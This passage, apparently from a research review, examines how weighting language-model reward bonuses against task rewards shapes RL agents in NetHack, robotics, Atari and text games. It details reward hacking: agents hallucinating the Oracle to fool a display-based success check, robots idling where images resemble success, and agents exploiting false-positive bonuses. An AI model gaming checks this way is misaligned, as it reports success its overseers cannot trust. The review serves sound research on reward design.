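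### ONI: different weights for dense and sparse tasks

Zheng and colleagues varied the bonus weight. For the lookup and classification variants, larger weights worked better in the sparse tasks, while smaller weights worked better in the score task. The ranking variant was less sensitive to the weight. Its score hardly changed, and larger weights helped only slightly in the sparse tasks.

On the score task, the score fell in Motif's sweep when the bonus was too weak and in ONI's when it was too strong. Klissarov and colleagues found that Motif did best at a ratio of about 1. For ONI, Zheng and colleagues chose a ratio of 1 for lookup and classification and 0.5 for ranking. The agreement is encouraging, but Zheng and colleagues took ONI's task weights from Motif, and the two systems compute their bonuses differently.

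Zheng and colleagues do not explain why ranking is less sensitive to the bonus weight. A likely reason is that lookup and classification give small and large successes the same bonus, so a larger weight obscures the difference in game score between them. Ranking gives better events a larger bonus, so raising its weight obscures less of that difference.

Measured by the ratio of bonus weight to task weight, $w/v$, the classification variant relies on the bonus much less in the sparse tasks than in the score task. The ratio is 0.04 in the sparse tasks and 1 in the score task. The bonus weight is higher in the sparse tasks (0.4 versus 0.1), but the task weight is a hundred times larger.

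The contradiction disappears once the first success is taken into account. Until then the task reward is zero, and multiplying zero by 10 changes nothing:

$$r = w\cdot r_{\text{bonus}} + 10\cdot 0 = w\cdot r_{\text{bonus}}$$

The agent learns from the bonus alone, whatever the printed ratio. Suppose that an agent triggers 50 different helpful messages in an episode, each of them once. Without discounting, the two rewards might add up as follows:

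| | Bonus | Task reward | Share from the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score task, 500 points gained | $50\times0.1=5$ | $500\times0.1=50$ | 9% |
| Oracle task, no success | $50\times0.4=20$ | 0 | 100% |
| Oracle task, success | $50\times0.4=20$ | $50\times10=500$ | 4% |

In the score task, the agent earns points from the first few minutes, so the bonus and the task reward both influence it from the start. In the sparse tasks, $w$ can be large while $w/v$ is small. A large $w$ gives the agent something to learn from before it succeeds, and a small $w/v$ makes success worth far more than further messages. Zheng and colleagues also used a weight of 0.4 for agents that received no task reward, as is the case for every sparse-task agent before its first success.

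This does not explain why 0.4 should work better than 0.1 when there is no other reward to compete with. If the training code standardises the advantages, a larger bonus can help only once the agent succeeds occasionally, by guiding it through the many episodes that still fail. Without standardisation, a larger bonus could also help before the first success. The sweep does not distinguish between these explanations.

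### Bonuses computed from images

A NetHack agent receives messages only occasionally, and count normalisation limits the reward it can get from each one. The robots trained by Fu and colleagues instead receive a bonus at every step. A vision-language model converts the camera image and an instruction such as "press a button from the top" into vectors. The bonus is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, multiplied by a weight that defaults to 0.05. The task reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise.

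Their sweep covered two tasks in which the position of the goal changes from episode to episode. A large weight on the bonus usually led to poor results, because the inaccurate bonus distracted the robot from the task reward. A small weight could slow learning or make the results more variable. With the default weight, their method succeeded 84 per cent of the time at opening a drawer and 64 per cent at pressing a button, compared with 40 and 16 per cent for an agent trained on the task reward alone. The results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 27 to 49 percentage points.

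These figures include two repairs that FuRL makes to the way the bonus is used. Fu and colleagues tested the effect of the repairs on ten tasks with fixed goals:

| Training | Average success over ten tasks |
|---|---|
| Task reward only | 37% |
| Image bonus only (an earlier method) | 0% |
| Both rewards, no repairs | 28% |
| Both rewards, with relay | 54% |
| Both rewards, with relay and alignment | 76% |

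The bonus alone solved none of the tasks, the opposite of Motif's result in the score task. Adding it to the task reward without repairs made the average worse. In one task, the robot had to open a door. It moved its gripper to where the gripper would be after the door had opened, and stayed there without touching the handle. The image looked enough like success to earn a good bonus.

Even a small weight like the default can matter a great deal when the robot collects the bonus at every step. Suppose that waiting in the wrong place raises the cosine by 0.2 compared with an ordinary position. At a weight of 0.05, the robot earns an extra 0.01 per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying there can earn it an extra 1 in total, as much as the reward for completing the task. At a weight of 0.5, it could earn ten times that reward by waiting.

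*Relay* helps the robot leave such places. Until the robot has collected enough successful experience, a second agent, trained only on the task reward, takes turns controlling it. Both agents learn from all the experience collected, so the main agent learns what lies beyond the place where it would have stopped. *Alignment* improves the bonus. Two small networks adjust the vectors so that images from successful episodes get a larger bonus than images from failures, and later images in a successful episode get a larger bonus than earlier ones. Together, the two changes raised the success rate from 28 to 76 per cent. With only five runs per task, the results for individual tasks are imprecise, but a gain of this size across ten tasks suggests that the quality of the bonus matters at least as much as its weight.

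Both FuRL and ONI include tasks with sparse rewards, but large bonus weights lowered scores in FuRL, while larger weights raised them in ONI. This may be because the agents collect the bonus differently. In ONI, staying in one place and repeating a message soon earns almost nothing, so a larger weight mainly encourages the agent to find new messages. In FuRL, a larger weight also encourages the agent to stay in a position that earns the bonus without helping it complete the task. The benefit of larger weights in ONI was also shown only for the values that Zheng and colleagues tried, and would presumably reverse at some point.

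In *SENSEI*, Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues (2025) combine a Motif-like bonus with a bonus for uncertainty. They asked GPT-4 which of two images from an environment was more interesting and trained a reward model on its answers. They used the uncertainty bonus instead of count normalisation because exact images are harder to count than messages. Several networks predict what will happen next, and the agent earns more where their predictions disagree. The agent receives no task reward while it explores, so the experiments don't directly measure the effect of $w/v$, but they show what can go wrong when a language-model bonus is used alone.

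Sancaktar and colleagues tested this in MiniHack, a set of smaller tasks built from NetHack, with ten runs per method. In one task, the agent must take a key to a locked door. Agents that received only the bonus for interesting images often picked up the key but did not explore enough to find the door and leave. In another task, the agent must use a key to open a chest, which ends the episode. These agents brought the key to the chest and then stayed beside it. Standing there with the key counted as interesting, and opening the chest would have ended the bonuses. Agents that also received the uncertainty bonus completed both tasks more often, even though completing them earned nothing during training.

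The balance between these two bonuses also changes with the agent's state. In the task with the locked door, the bonus for interesting images has ten times the weight of the uncertainty bonus in most states. Once the agent reaches a state in roughly the most interesting tenth, this drops to 0.3 times. The agent therefore heads for the key and then experiments with it. Sancaktar and colleagues report that this rule is less sensitive to its exact settings than a pair of fixed weights.

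### Adjusting the weight during training

A sweep is expensive, and its result may not carry over to another task. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, propose a method that adjusts the balance while the agent trains. They begin with the requirement that a bonus should never cost the agent any task reward. If $T(\pi)$ is the task return of a policy and $B(\pi)$ its bonus return, the problem is

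$$\max_{\pi}\; T(\pi)+B(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad T(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}T(\pi')$$

Among all the policies with the highest possible task return, the agent should choose the one with the highest bonus. Unfortunately, nobody knows the highest possible task return in advance. Chen and colleagues therefore train two policies side by side, one on the task reward alone and one on a mixture of both rewards, and use the first as a benchmark for the second. The mixed policy learns from

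$$r=(1+\alpha)\,r_{\text{task}}+r_{\text{bonus}}$$

The number $\alpha$ is never negative, and the weight ratio is $1/(1+\alpha)$. From time to time, the method, called EIPO, compares the task returns of the two policies and updates $\alpha$ with a step size $\eta$:

$$\alpha\leftarrow\alpha-\eta\,\big[T(\pi_{\text{mixed}})-T(\pi_{\text{task}})\big]$$

Suppose $\eta$ is 0.1 and $\alpha$ is 1, which gives a weight ratio of 0.5. If the mixed policy earns 10 less task reward than the benchmark, $\alpha$ rises to 2 and the ratio falls to 0.33, so the bonus has less influence. If it earns 5 more, $\alpha$ falls to 0.5 and the ratio rises to 0.67, so the bonus has more influence.

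Running both policies separately would double the amount of play, so EIPO alternates between them. Each policy learns from the other's games as well as its own, which works only if the two stay similar. PPO helps keep them similar by limiting the size of updates.

Chen and colleagues tested EIPO on 61 Atari games with random network distillation as the bonus, using at least five runs per game. They estimated that random network distillation with the same fixed weight in every game had a 0.49 probability of beating training on the task reward alone, so on the whole the bonus did not help. EIPO had a 0.65 probability of beating training on the task reward alone (95 per cent confidence interval 0.62 to 0.67).

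Chen and colleagues also tested whether a carefully chosen fixed weight could match EIPO. In each of several games, they tried several weights, chosen by the size of the weighted bonus relative to the task reward. No weight worked consistently. Making the weighted bonus about equal to the task reward greatly improved results in *James Bond* but harmed them in *Yars' Revenge*. A large bonus also beat a small one in *James Bond*, although researchers consider it an easy game to explore. EIPO outperformed the fixed weights even when they were tuned to each game, which suggests that the best balance changes during training.

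The improvement came mainly from games where the bonus had hurt performance. In the games where random network distillation already helped, EIPO scored an average of 436 on a scale relative to PPO, while the same bonus with a fixed weight and normalised task rewards scored 427. The confidence intervals, roughly 109 to 875 and 87 to 852, overlap almost completely.

All these experiments used novelty bonuses, so it is uncertain how well EIPO would work with a language model's judgements. Chen and colleagues suggest that it could balance other kinds of added reward, but when they replaced random network distillation with another novelty bonus, the gains were less consistent. They also note that EIPO can only be as good as the bonus it adjusts.

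Sparse tasks would pose a further difficulty because both policies have a task return of zero until the first success in the oracle task, so an exact comparison between them gives no reason to change $\alpha$. The ratio also can never rise above 1, because $\alpha$ cannot be negative. An experimenter would still have to choose a sensible size for the bonus before the first success, when the agent depends on it most.

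EIPO's constraint protects only the task reward. If a bonus made a NetHack agent spare its pet and lose a few points as a result, EIPO would weaken the bonus in response to the lower score.

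## How the balance of weights changes human-like behaviour

Klissarov and colleagues counted how often NetHack agents killed their own pet. Agents trained on the game score alone did so 99.4 per cent of the time (reported spread ±0.63), compared with 33.4 per cent (±25.14) for agents trained on the language-model bonus alone. These groups are the two extremes of the weight ratio, and the difference between them is the most direct evidence that the balance of rewards affects how human-like an agent's behaviour is. However, Klissarov and colleagues reasonably assumed that most people would spare the pet and did not measure how often human players kill theirs.

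### Why the score favours killing the pet

An agent gains points by killing its pet. It can also gain more points later, because the pet would have killed monsters that the agent can now kill itself. Over a long game, the pet's help in fights may be worth more than these points, but agents trained on the score alone tend to die early.

Both reasons are weaker without the score. The bonus-only agent gets no reward for points. It still benefits from killing monsters itself, since "You kill the newt!" is one of the messages the reward model rates highly, but count normalisation reduces the reward for killing a second newt to an eighth of the reward for the first. The agent therefore loses very little when a pet takes some of the later kills.

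The fall from 99 to 33 per cent could therefore come mostly from removing the score, whatever replaced it. A useful control would be agents trained only on a novelty bonus, which also gives them no particular reason to kill the pet. If they too killed their pets about a third of the time, the improvement could not be attributed to the language model's judgement. Klissarov and colleagues trained such agents but don't report how often these agents killed their pets.

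They also do not explain what the ± stands for. It cannot be the standard deviation over individual games, which would be about 47 percentage points for an event that happens in a third of games. If it is the standard deviation over ten runs, as in their main results, the true average for bonus-only agents probably lies between 15 and 51 per cent. If it is a 95 per cent confidence interval, which they use elsewhere, the range is 8 to 59 per cent. Both ranges are far below 99.4 per cent, so a few lucky runs do not explain the difference between the two groups.

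The behaviour of a single agent is much harder to predict. The average and standard deviation would be almost exactly as reported if the agents in five runs killed the pet in 10 per cent of games and those in the other five killed it in 57 per cent. Agents trained with the same reward can evidently develop quite different habits, whereas those trained on the score develop the same habit nearly every time.

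### Three styles of play

The difference involving the pet is part of a broader difference in how the agents play. Score-only agents rush down the dungeon, bonus-only agents fight more and live longer, and agents with both rewards use their fighting skill to go deeper.

Klissarov and colleagues describe the bonus-only agent as the closest to a human player. This is plausible, because a sensible beginner in NetHack builds up strength before going deeper. But an expert who wants to win must eventually descend, which the mixed agent does more readily. Klissarov and colleagues did not plot human games on the same measures, so the comparison rests on their knowledge of how people play.

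The mixed agent collects more gold and points than either of the agents trained on a pure reward, so it is not halfway between them. Klissarov and colleagues do not report how often it kills its pet. Averaging the other two agents' rates would not give a reliable estimate, because the mixed agent's rate might also fall outside their range.

A rough calculation suggests that mixed agents kill their pets often. Suppose that killing the pet adds 20 points to the score. At Motif's default weights, those points are worth as much to the agent as 20 new messages with a standardised value of 1. Sparing the pet pays only if a living pet brings enough reward in other ways. If it helped the agent to reach five extra messages of that value and had no other effect on the score, the agent would do better to spare it only when

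$$5w > 20v, \quad\text{that is,}\quad \frac{w}{v} > 4$$

Motif's sweep of the task weight started at a ratio of 1 and went down, so it did not reach this region, and Klissarov and colleagues did not count the pets. The numbers are invented, though, and a mixed agent might get more use from its pet if it lives longer than a score-only agent.

Measuring the real curve would take more runs than most of these experiments use. With a standard deviation of 25 points between runs, ten runs at each of two ratios would reliably detect a difference of about 30 points in the rate of pet killing, while a difference of 20 points would take about 25 runs at each ratio.

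### What the bonus says about pets

A larger bonus weight would not necessarily make the agent kinder to animals. The reward model places "You kick the kitten" among its least preferred messages, but the same list contains "You swap places with your kitten", which appears when the player harmlessly walks past the pet. The low values may arise because the language model rates messages about kittens as largely irrelevant to progress in the game.

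Motif sets rewards below the median to zero, including those for both messages, so the agent receives no penalty for the kick at any bonus weight.

The wording of the prompt has a clearer effect on the bonus than any dislike of cruelty. Klissarov and colleagues wrote three variants of a basic prompt that contained no advice about the game. Each told the language model to favour one kind of agent and to reject the others, and each produced a new reward model and a new set of agents, trained on the bonus alone. They report the change relative to the basic prompt, with 95 per cent confidence intervals:

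| Prompt favours | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting gold | Gold collected | +106% (64 to 157) |
| Going down | Dungeon level reached | +17% (9 to 26) |
| Combat | Monsters killed | +150% (140 to 161) |

Klissarov and colleagues looked for the messages that rose furthest in each new ranking to see what had changed in the reward. Under the combat prompt, one of these was "Really attack the little dog?", which the game asks before the player strikes a peaceful creature or a pet. Under the prompt for going down, messages about swapping places with the pet moved up instead. The researchers attribute this to the language model interpreting those messages as a sign of swift movement.

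The effect of the bonus weight $w$ on pets therefore depends on the prompt. A larger $w$ at least weakens the incentive that comes from the score under the default prompt, but it may strengthen the incentive to attack under the combat prompt. The question appears before the attack, so an agent could collect the bonus and then answer no. Klissarov and colleagues do not report how many pets the combat agents killed. An experimenter who wants humane behaviour would have to ask for it in the prompt and probably also allow negative bonuses.

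### Moral judgements weighed against game reward

Text adventure games allow a more direct test, because researchers have labelled the harmful acts in them and can count how many an agent commits. In these experiments, a language model judges whether an action is wrong, and a weight sets how much that judgement counts relative to the game's reward.

In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) annotated the source code of 25 adventure games by Infocom. They gave every harmful act a severity from 1 to 3, with trespassing at 1, theft at 2 and killing a person at 3. An agent's *immorality* is the total severity of its acts that harm others during an episode.

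Their agent estimates the future reward $Q(c,a)$ of each possible action $a$ in context $c$, and chooses actions with probability proportional to $e^{Q}$. A separate language model, RoBERTa-large, which had learned from short descriptions of everyday right and wrong, gives each action an immorality score $f(a)$. If the score exceeds a threshold $\tau$, the agent's estimate is reduced by a fixed amount $\kappa$ (the paper's symbol is $\gamma$):

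$$Q'(c,a)=Q(c,a)-\kappa\,\mathbb{1}[f(a)>\tau]$$

Hendrycks and colleagues set $\kappa$ to 10 in every experiment. The odds of choosing a flagged action over an unflagged one fall exponentially with $\kappa$, so this setting makes them about 22,000 times lower than with no penalty, which amounts to a ban. At $\kappa=1$, they would be only 2.7 times lower. Because the experiments used only one value, the results do not show how harm declines as the weight grows.

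They did compare the ban with a reward penalty, which is closer to what the bonus weight does in Motif. In this version the agent loses 0.5 from its reward for each action judged immoral and has to learn from experience to avoid such actions. Both methods also had a version in which the annotations replaced the language model as judge:

| Method | Judge | Immorality | Game completed | Immorality per 1% completed |
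|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game reward only | None | 3.13 | 3.68% | 0.85 |
| Penalty of 0.5 | Language model | 2.15 | 3.68% | 0.58 |
| Penalty of 0.5 | Annotations | 1.26 | 3.64% | 0.35 |
| Ban | Language model | 1.90 | 3.64% | 0.52 |
| Ban | Annotations | 0.13 | 3.52% | 0.04 |
| Expert walkthrough | None | 14.12 | 100% | 0.14 |

With the language model as judge, the ban reduced immorality by 39 per cent and the penalty reduced it by 31 per cent. The paper's text reports 64 per cent for the ban, but the figures in its tables give 39. With the annotations as judge, the ban reduced immorality by 96 per cent and the penalty reduced it by 60 per cent. Better judgement therefore helped more than switching from a mild penalty to a ban. RoBERTa's input was only the words of the action, without the situation, and it answered 63.4 per cent of the questions correctly on a difficult test of everyday morality.

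The threshold also mattered. Without it, when Hendrycks and colleagues subtracted an amount proportional to the raw score, immorality was 2.42 and completion fell to 3.08 per cent, because small errors in the score affected every decision. Their agent learns to avoid actions that the language model condemns, while Motif uses a threshold to keep the other end of the scale, so its agent learns from events that the language model likes.

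Neither method reduced the agents' progress much, but there was little to reduce, since none of them earned even 4 per cent of the available score on average. In the expert walkthroughs, 17.2 per cent of the actions that earned points were immoral by the same annotations, so an agent good enough to finish the games would face conflicts between scoring and acting morally that these agents rarely reached.

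The walkthroughs also show that moral behaviour and human-like behaviour differ. The human experts who wrote them caused far more harm per episode than any agent, because they finished the games and some puzzles require theft or violence. Relative to their progress, they caused much less harm than the ordinary agents but more than three times as much as the agent that obeyed the annotations. A strong enough penalty can therefore make an agent behave more morally, for the progress it makes, than the human experts.

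The annotations only partly match ordinary opinion. In *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives*, Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) showed crowdworkers 210 annotated moments from the games, each with the 15 turns before it. The workers considered 81 per cent of the moments morally relevant and agreed with the annotation about whether the act was good or bad in 67 per cent of cases. They matched the full label, including the severity and who was affected, in only 24 per cent. They also agreed only moderately with each other. A small change in an immorality score may therefore be a poor guide to what most people would think of the agent.

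Ammanabrolu and colleagues therefore dropped severity from their own measure. Their method, GALAD, applies the moral judgement before the agent starts learning the task. A small language model learns from records of play to propose actions, and a larger model trained on moral judgements reduces the influence of examples it classifies as bad. The agent then learns from the game's reward alone, choosing among proposed actions that are seldom harmful. They report 25 per cent less harmful behaviour than strong earlier methods and 4 per cent better task performance. This avoids the trade-off between two rewards during training, although the experimenter must still decide how strongly to filter the examples.

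### When the agents are good enough to lose something

MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that Pan and colleagues released in 2023, consists of 134 text games in which the player chooses from a list of actions. Its annotations cover deception, killing, stealing and other violations, as well as power-seeking and harm to other characters' well-being. Agents playing these games earn well over twice as many points as random play, so a loss of performance is easier to see than in the Infocom games.

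Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, varied the strength of the moral judgement in ten of these games. They first trained an agent on game reward alone. Afterwards, without further training, they mixed its action probabilities with those of a classifier, a small language model trained to recognise one type of harm:

$$\pi(a)=(1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{agent}}(a)+\alpha\,P_{\text{classifier}}(a)$$

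At $\alpha=0$ the agent acts as it was trained to, and at $\alpha=1$ the classifier makes every choice. Harm is measured relative to an agent that acts at random, which scores 100:

| Agent | Points | Killing | Deception | All violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Game reward only ($\alpha=0$) | 29.7 | 162 | 142 | 162 |
| Mixed ($\alpha=0.5$) | 15.6 | 101 | 79 | 100 |
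| Classifier only ($\alpha=1$) | 11.9 | 50 | 65 | 95 |
| Penalty during training | 27.7 | 102 | 98 | 106 |

For the mixed and classifier-only agents, the killing and deception columns each show results for an agent steered away from that harm, and the last column averages results over agents with different targets.

Halfway along the scale, killing falls by more than a third and the agent loses nearly half its points. At the far end, killing falls by another half, but the agent scores no better than random play. None of these three settings removes most of the harm while keeping most of the score.

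The agent in the last row of the table comes much closer. It uses the method of Pan and colleagues, which subtracts a penalty from the estimated value of harmful actions during training, much as Hendrycks and colleagues did. It kept 93 per cent of the points and reduced violations almost as much as the half-and-half mixture. Mujtaba and colleagues present their own method as better aligned, and it is for specific harms such as deception. But an agent penalised during training can look for another route to its goal, whereas a penalty applied afterwards can only pull it away from the route it knows. If the same holds for NetHack, that is a reason to include the language model's judgement in the reward from the start, with enough weight to change the agent's behaviour.

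These experiments show that changing the strength setting can reduce harm, and that the relationship between the two can be measured. They do not show how the weight of Motif's bonus affects its agents' treatment of pets, because the classifiers identify harmful acts directly and Motif's bonus is never negative.

### People and agents in Crafter

Human-like behaviour can mean exploring an unfamiliar world as a person does, as well as sparing a pet or avoiding theft. *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025) compared people with trained agents in Crafter. Twenty-four adults and 26 children aged 8 to 12 played for up to 20 minutes. They learned what the buttons did but were given no goal and saw no score. The agents trained for a million steps on one of three rewards: Crafter's own task reward, a bonus for reaching the edge of familiar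 territory, or a bonus for visiting varied states. Each reward had 13 runs.

Adults did better than both kinds of bonus-trained agent on all five measures of exploration, including the share of the map visited and the number of achievements unlocked. The agents trained on the task reward came closest to adults. On average, they unlocked a comparable number of achievements per episode, which is unsurprising because the task reward is given for exactly those achievements. However, they needed more than 100 times as many steps to reach that number.

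In NetHack, the bonus made agents more human-like by the measures Klissarov and colleagues chose, whereas in Crafter the task reward did. The two bonuses in Crafter reward novelty regardless of what people consider worthwhile, so the result is not evidence against rewards from language models. But it shows that an agent can match people's achievements without learning as they do. Lidayan and colleagues also measured how much new information each player gained per episode, and people stayed well ahead of all the agents throughout.

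One of their findings is relevant to bonuses based on suggested goals, as in ELLM. Many of the children talked to themselves while they played, and about 21 per cent of their remarks stated a goal, such as "I need meat!", compared with 10 per cent for adults. Among the ten children who spoke enough to analyse, those who stated goals more often also unlocked more achievements per episode, with a correlation of 0.8. Lidayan and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, and with ten children it cannot show whether naming goals helps or whether capable players have more goals to name. Nobody has yet run the same comparison on an agent trained with ELLM's goals, at any bonus weight.

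## Shortcuts that appear when the two rewards are added

In the oracle task, agents that received both rewards succeeded in about 30 per cent of episodes, while agents that received only one of them never found the Oracle. Klissarov and colleagues found that the successful agents had learned to hallucinate the Oracle. These agents almost never left the first level of the dungeon, and the Oracle is at least four levels further down.

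### How an agent hallucinates the Oracle

The trick takes several steps, and the agent has to carry them out in order:

1. The agent stays alive on the first level, often for thousands of steps, until it meets a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen.
2. It kills the yellow mold.
3. It immediately eats the corpse and begins to hallucinate. Monsters now look like randomly chosen creatures from elsewhere in the game.
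4. It waits for another monster to come close and does not attack it, even if the monster attacks first.
5. The monster takes on the appearance of the Oracle, and the task ends in success.

The last step works because the program checks for success by looking for the Oracle's symbol in the squares next to the agent. It reads the same display as the player, so a hallucination that changes the display also changes the result of the check.

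The agent makes this reliable by pressing Enter, which changes the monster's appearance without letting any game time pass, so the monster never gets a turn to attack. NetHack has about 385 types of monster. If each is equally likely to appear, about 270 presses give the agent an even chance of seeing the Oracle. Without pressing Enter, it would have to stand beside a monster for about 137 turns to have a 30 per cent chance, and a beginner would probably die first.

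Each press still counts as a training step, so the reward is discounted. With a discount factor of 0.99, the reward of 500 is worth about 34 from 267 steps away, which is still hundreds of times the value of a good new message.

### Skill from the bonus, incentive from the task

The language-model bonus teaches the agent to survive and fight, and it also rewards some of the steps in the trick. Motif's reward model ranks messages about killing monsters among the highest, along with two prompts that appear when the player tries to eat, such as "There is a sewer rat corpse here; eat it?" An agent that collects these bonuses will kill and eat many things, eventually including a yellow mold.

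Only the task reward makes the next step, standing still and waiting for the Oracle's symbol, worthwhile. An agent trained only on the bonus has a reason to fight instead, because attacking a monster can bring more messages of the kind the reward model favours. Such agents may have hallucinated from time to time, but they gained nothing from seeing the Oracle. They were not avoiding the Oracle to keep playing, because Klissarov and colleagues let the episode continue after success in these runs.

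Agents trained on the task reward alone had an incentive to complete the task but lacked the skill. They never completed it even once, so they never had a reason to fight or eat.

The language model had finished comparing messages before the agent began to train, so it did not suggest the trick. The agent presumably found it by accident, and PPO then reinforced it.

### Are the names apt?

The name *misalignment by composition* fits what Klissarov and colleagues observed, because the agents learned the trick only when they received both rewards. It is less convincing as an explanation, since the agent trained on the task reward alone was aligned only because it lacked the skill to cheat.

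It helps to compare the oracle task with a case in which the addition itself causes the problem. Suppose that an agent can choose among three policies:

| Policy | Task return | Bonus return | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, acceptable | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| B, acceptable | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| C, unacceptable | 6 | 6 | 12 |

The best policy is A under the task reward alone, B under the bonus alone, and C under their sum. So even an agent that always found the best policy would misbehave when it received both rewards, but not when it received either one alone.

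The oracle task is probably different, because the task reward is the same for a hallucinated Oracle as for a real one, and the hallucinated one seems easier to reach. A sufficiently capable agent would therefore have learned the trick from the task reward alone. One could test this by taking an agent that has already learned to fight from the bonus, removing the bonus, and continuing to train it on the task reward. If the agent then learned to hallucinate the Oracle, adding the two rewards together would not be necessary for the trick to appear. Klissarov and colleagues do not report such an experiment.

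*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) offers a remedy for cases like policy C. The method transforms each reward before adding them, so that a high total requires both rewards to be reasonably high. Models trained on a plain sum often did very well on one reward and poorly on the other. The transformed sum gave more balanced results and performed much better once training had moved the model far from its starting point. This might not help in the oracle task, because a hallucinating agent fully satisfies the success check and can collect a reasonable bonus along the way.

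This sort of behaviour is also called *wireheading*, which usually means obtaining reward by interfering with the signal that is supposed to measure success. The word partly fits, because eating the corpse corrupts the display on which the check depends. But the agent uses ordinary moves that the game allows and does not alter the program that computes its reward. Nothing in the experiment suggests that it distinguishes a real Oracle from a false one, and an agent that stays on the first level has never met the real one.

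Testing each reward separately is not enough. A weak agent may behave well under a faulty reward only because it cannot reach the situations where the reward is wrong.

### Changing the prompt, the language model and the success check

Klissarov and colleagues reworded the language model's prompt with almost no change in meaning. They replaced "descriptions" with "messages", asked the model to comment on its uncertainty, and asked it which message showed improvement towards the goal. Agents trained with the resulting bonus went down through the dungeon and looked for the real Oracle.

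The task reward and the success check had not changed, so the trick should have earned just as much reward as before. The agent probably learned slightly different habits from the new bonus and so reached the real Oracle first, after which PPO strengthened that route. The two prompts produced no significant difference in performance on the score task, so comparing them only on that task would not have revealed that one of them led to hallucination. This comparison covers only one alternative wording and does not show which of the changes mattered.

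With the default prompt, agents trained with the bonus from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 succeeded at the Oracle task much more consistently than those trained with the 13- and 7-billion-parameter versions. The success rate counts hallucinated Oracles as well as real ones, and agents trained with the larger model's bonus relied on the trick, so the larger model probably led to more cheating. Its agents also did better at reaching the third dungeon level, which suggests that its bonus taught more useful skills in general.

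Zheng and colleagues did not find the same effect with newer models. They ran Motif again with the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, with five runs for each, and saw no significant difference between the two in either the score task or the oracle task. The newer small model may judge messages well enough. Five runs may also be too few to detect a moderate difference.

Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that agents can cheat in the oracle task but keep it because it is still a difficult sparse-reward problem. The possible cheating makes some of the results hard to interpret. ONI's classification variant matched Motif in every task except this one, where it did somewhat worse. If Motif's extra successes came from hallucinating, ONI's agent might have behaved better despite its lower success rate. ONI's version of NetHack also includes shortcuts for eating and for drinking potions,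 and some potions cause hallucination, so its agents may have had a second way to hallucinate. Zheng and colleagues do not report how their agents reached the Oracle.

Changing the success check gives the clearest evidence about the cause. Klissarov and colleagues tested a version called *oracle-sober*, which required the agent to stand beside the Oracle without hallucinating. Motif still succeeded with both rewards, though less often, and agents trained with the bonus alone did slightly better than the rival methods. The agents could therefore learn to reach the real Oracle, and correcting the task reward alone ruled out the trick. The lower success rate also supports the view that hallucinating the Oracle is easier than finding it.

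The researchers suggest that a more specific prompt could raise the success rate in this version. Two branches of the dungeon lead down and only one contains the Oracle, so the prompt could encourage the agent to take that branch.

### When the bonus rewards the wrong thing

In the oracle task, the agent exploits the task reward. An agent can also exploit the bonus, as did the robot that hovered near a door handle because the camera image resembled success, and the NetHack agent that pursued armour in endless loops without count normalisation. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied this problem with bonuses from vision-language models in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*. They distinguish *false positives*, where the agent gets a bonus without following the instruction, from *false negatives*, where it follows the instruction but gets no bonus.

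The experiments used three environments. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very sparse rewards, the agent had 97 written instructions, such as "climb down the middle ladder". In Minigrid, it had to touch several objects in the right order. In Crafter, it followed a fixed list of instructions that led towards mining a diamond. The bonus depended on the cosine similarity between the current instruction and what the agent had just done. The agent could receive up to 2.0 for each instruction in an episode before the next one became active, so it could move on by collecting enough partial credit without completing the instruction.

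Huang and colleagues altered matching pairs of instructions and recordings to see what the similarity measure missed. They played recordings backwards, added "do not" to instructions, swapped the order of two steps, and cut off the second half of a task. The altered pairs no longer matched but still received high similarity values. During training in Montezuma's Revenge, agents earned bonuses in many places unrelated to the goal, including places where they fell off cliffs.

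The table shows results for one of their two reward models, a variant of ELLM that uses the fixed instructions. DEIR is a bonus for novelty, and BiMI is the remedy that Huang and colleagues propose. The scores use Crafter's formula, applied to the individual steps of each task:

| Added to the task reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
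| Novelty bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Image bonus | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| Image and novelty bonuses | 0.178 | 30.9 | 11.8 |
| Image bonus with BiMI | 0.156 | 33.6 | 9.4 |
| Image bonus with BiMI, and novelty bonus | 0.279 | 56.2 | 13.1 |

Without the remedy, the image bonus reduced the score in Minigrid and Crafter and made almost no difference in Montezuma's Revenge. (PPO's 16.8 in Crafter is far above the 4.6 that Hafner reported because Huang and colleagues used a different network and newer training settings.)

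About 98 per cent of the pairs that the image bonus's reward model accepted on test data from Crafter were correct. But the test data came from expert play, and a learning agent does many things an expert would not. It also repeats whatever is rewarded, so a mistake that is rare in the test data can become a large part of the agent's experience.

To separate false positives from other problems, Huang and colleagues replaced the image bonus with simulated ones that read the agent's position directly from Montezuma's Revenge. The agent had to pass through three rooms and leave by a particular door. Random network distillation supplied a novelty bonus in most of the runs:

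| Added to the task reward | Success rate | Area under the learning curve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | All runs failed |
| Perfect instruction bonus | 100% | 0.287 |
| Novelty bonus | 100% | 0.550 |
| Novelty and perfect instruction bonuses | 100% | 0.608 |
| Novelty bonus and instruction bonus with small rewards near each target | 73.3% | 0.183 |
| Novelty bonus and instruction bonus that ignores the order of steps | 16.7% | 0.051 |

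A larger area means the agent learned faster. The novelty bonus alone, which can be seen as an instruction bonus that misses every success, did much better than the combinations with false positives. In the worst case, the agent kept trying to follow the last instruction, "walk left to the door", before it had collected the key. Completing every step would have earned it the maximum bonus, but it rarely got that far.

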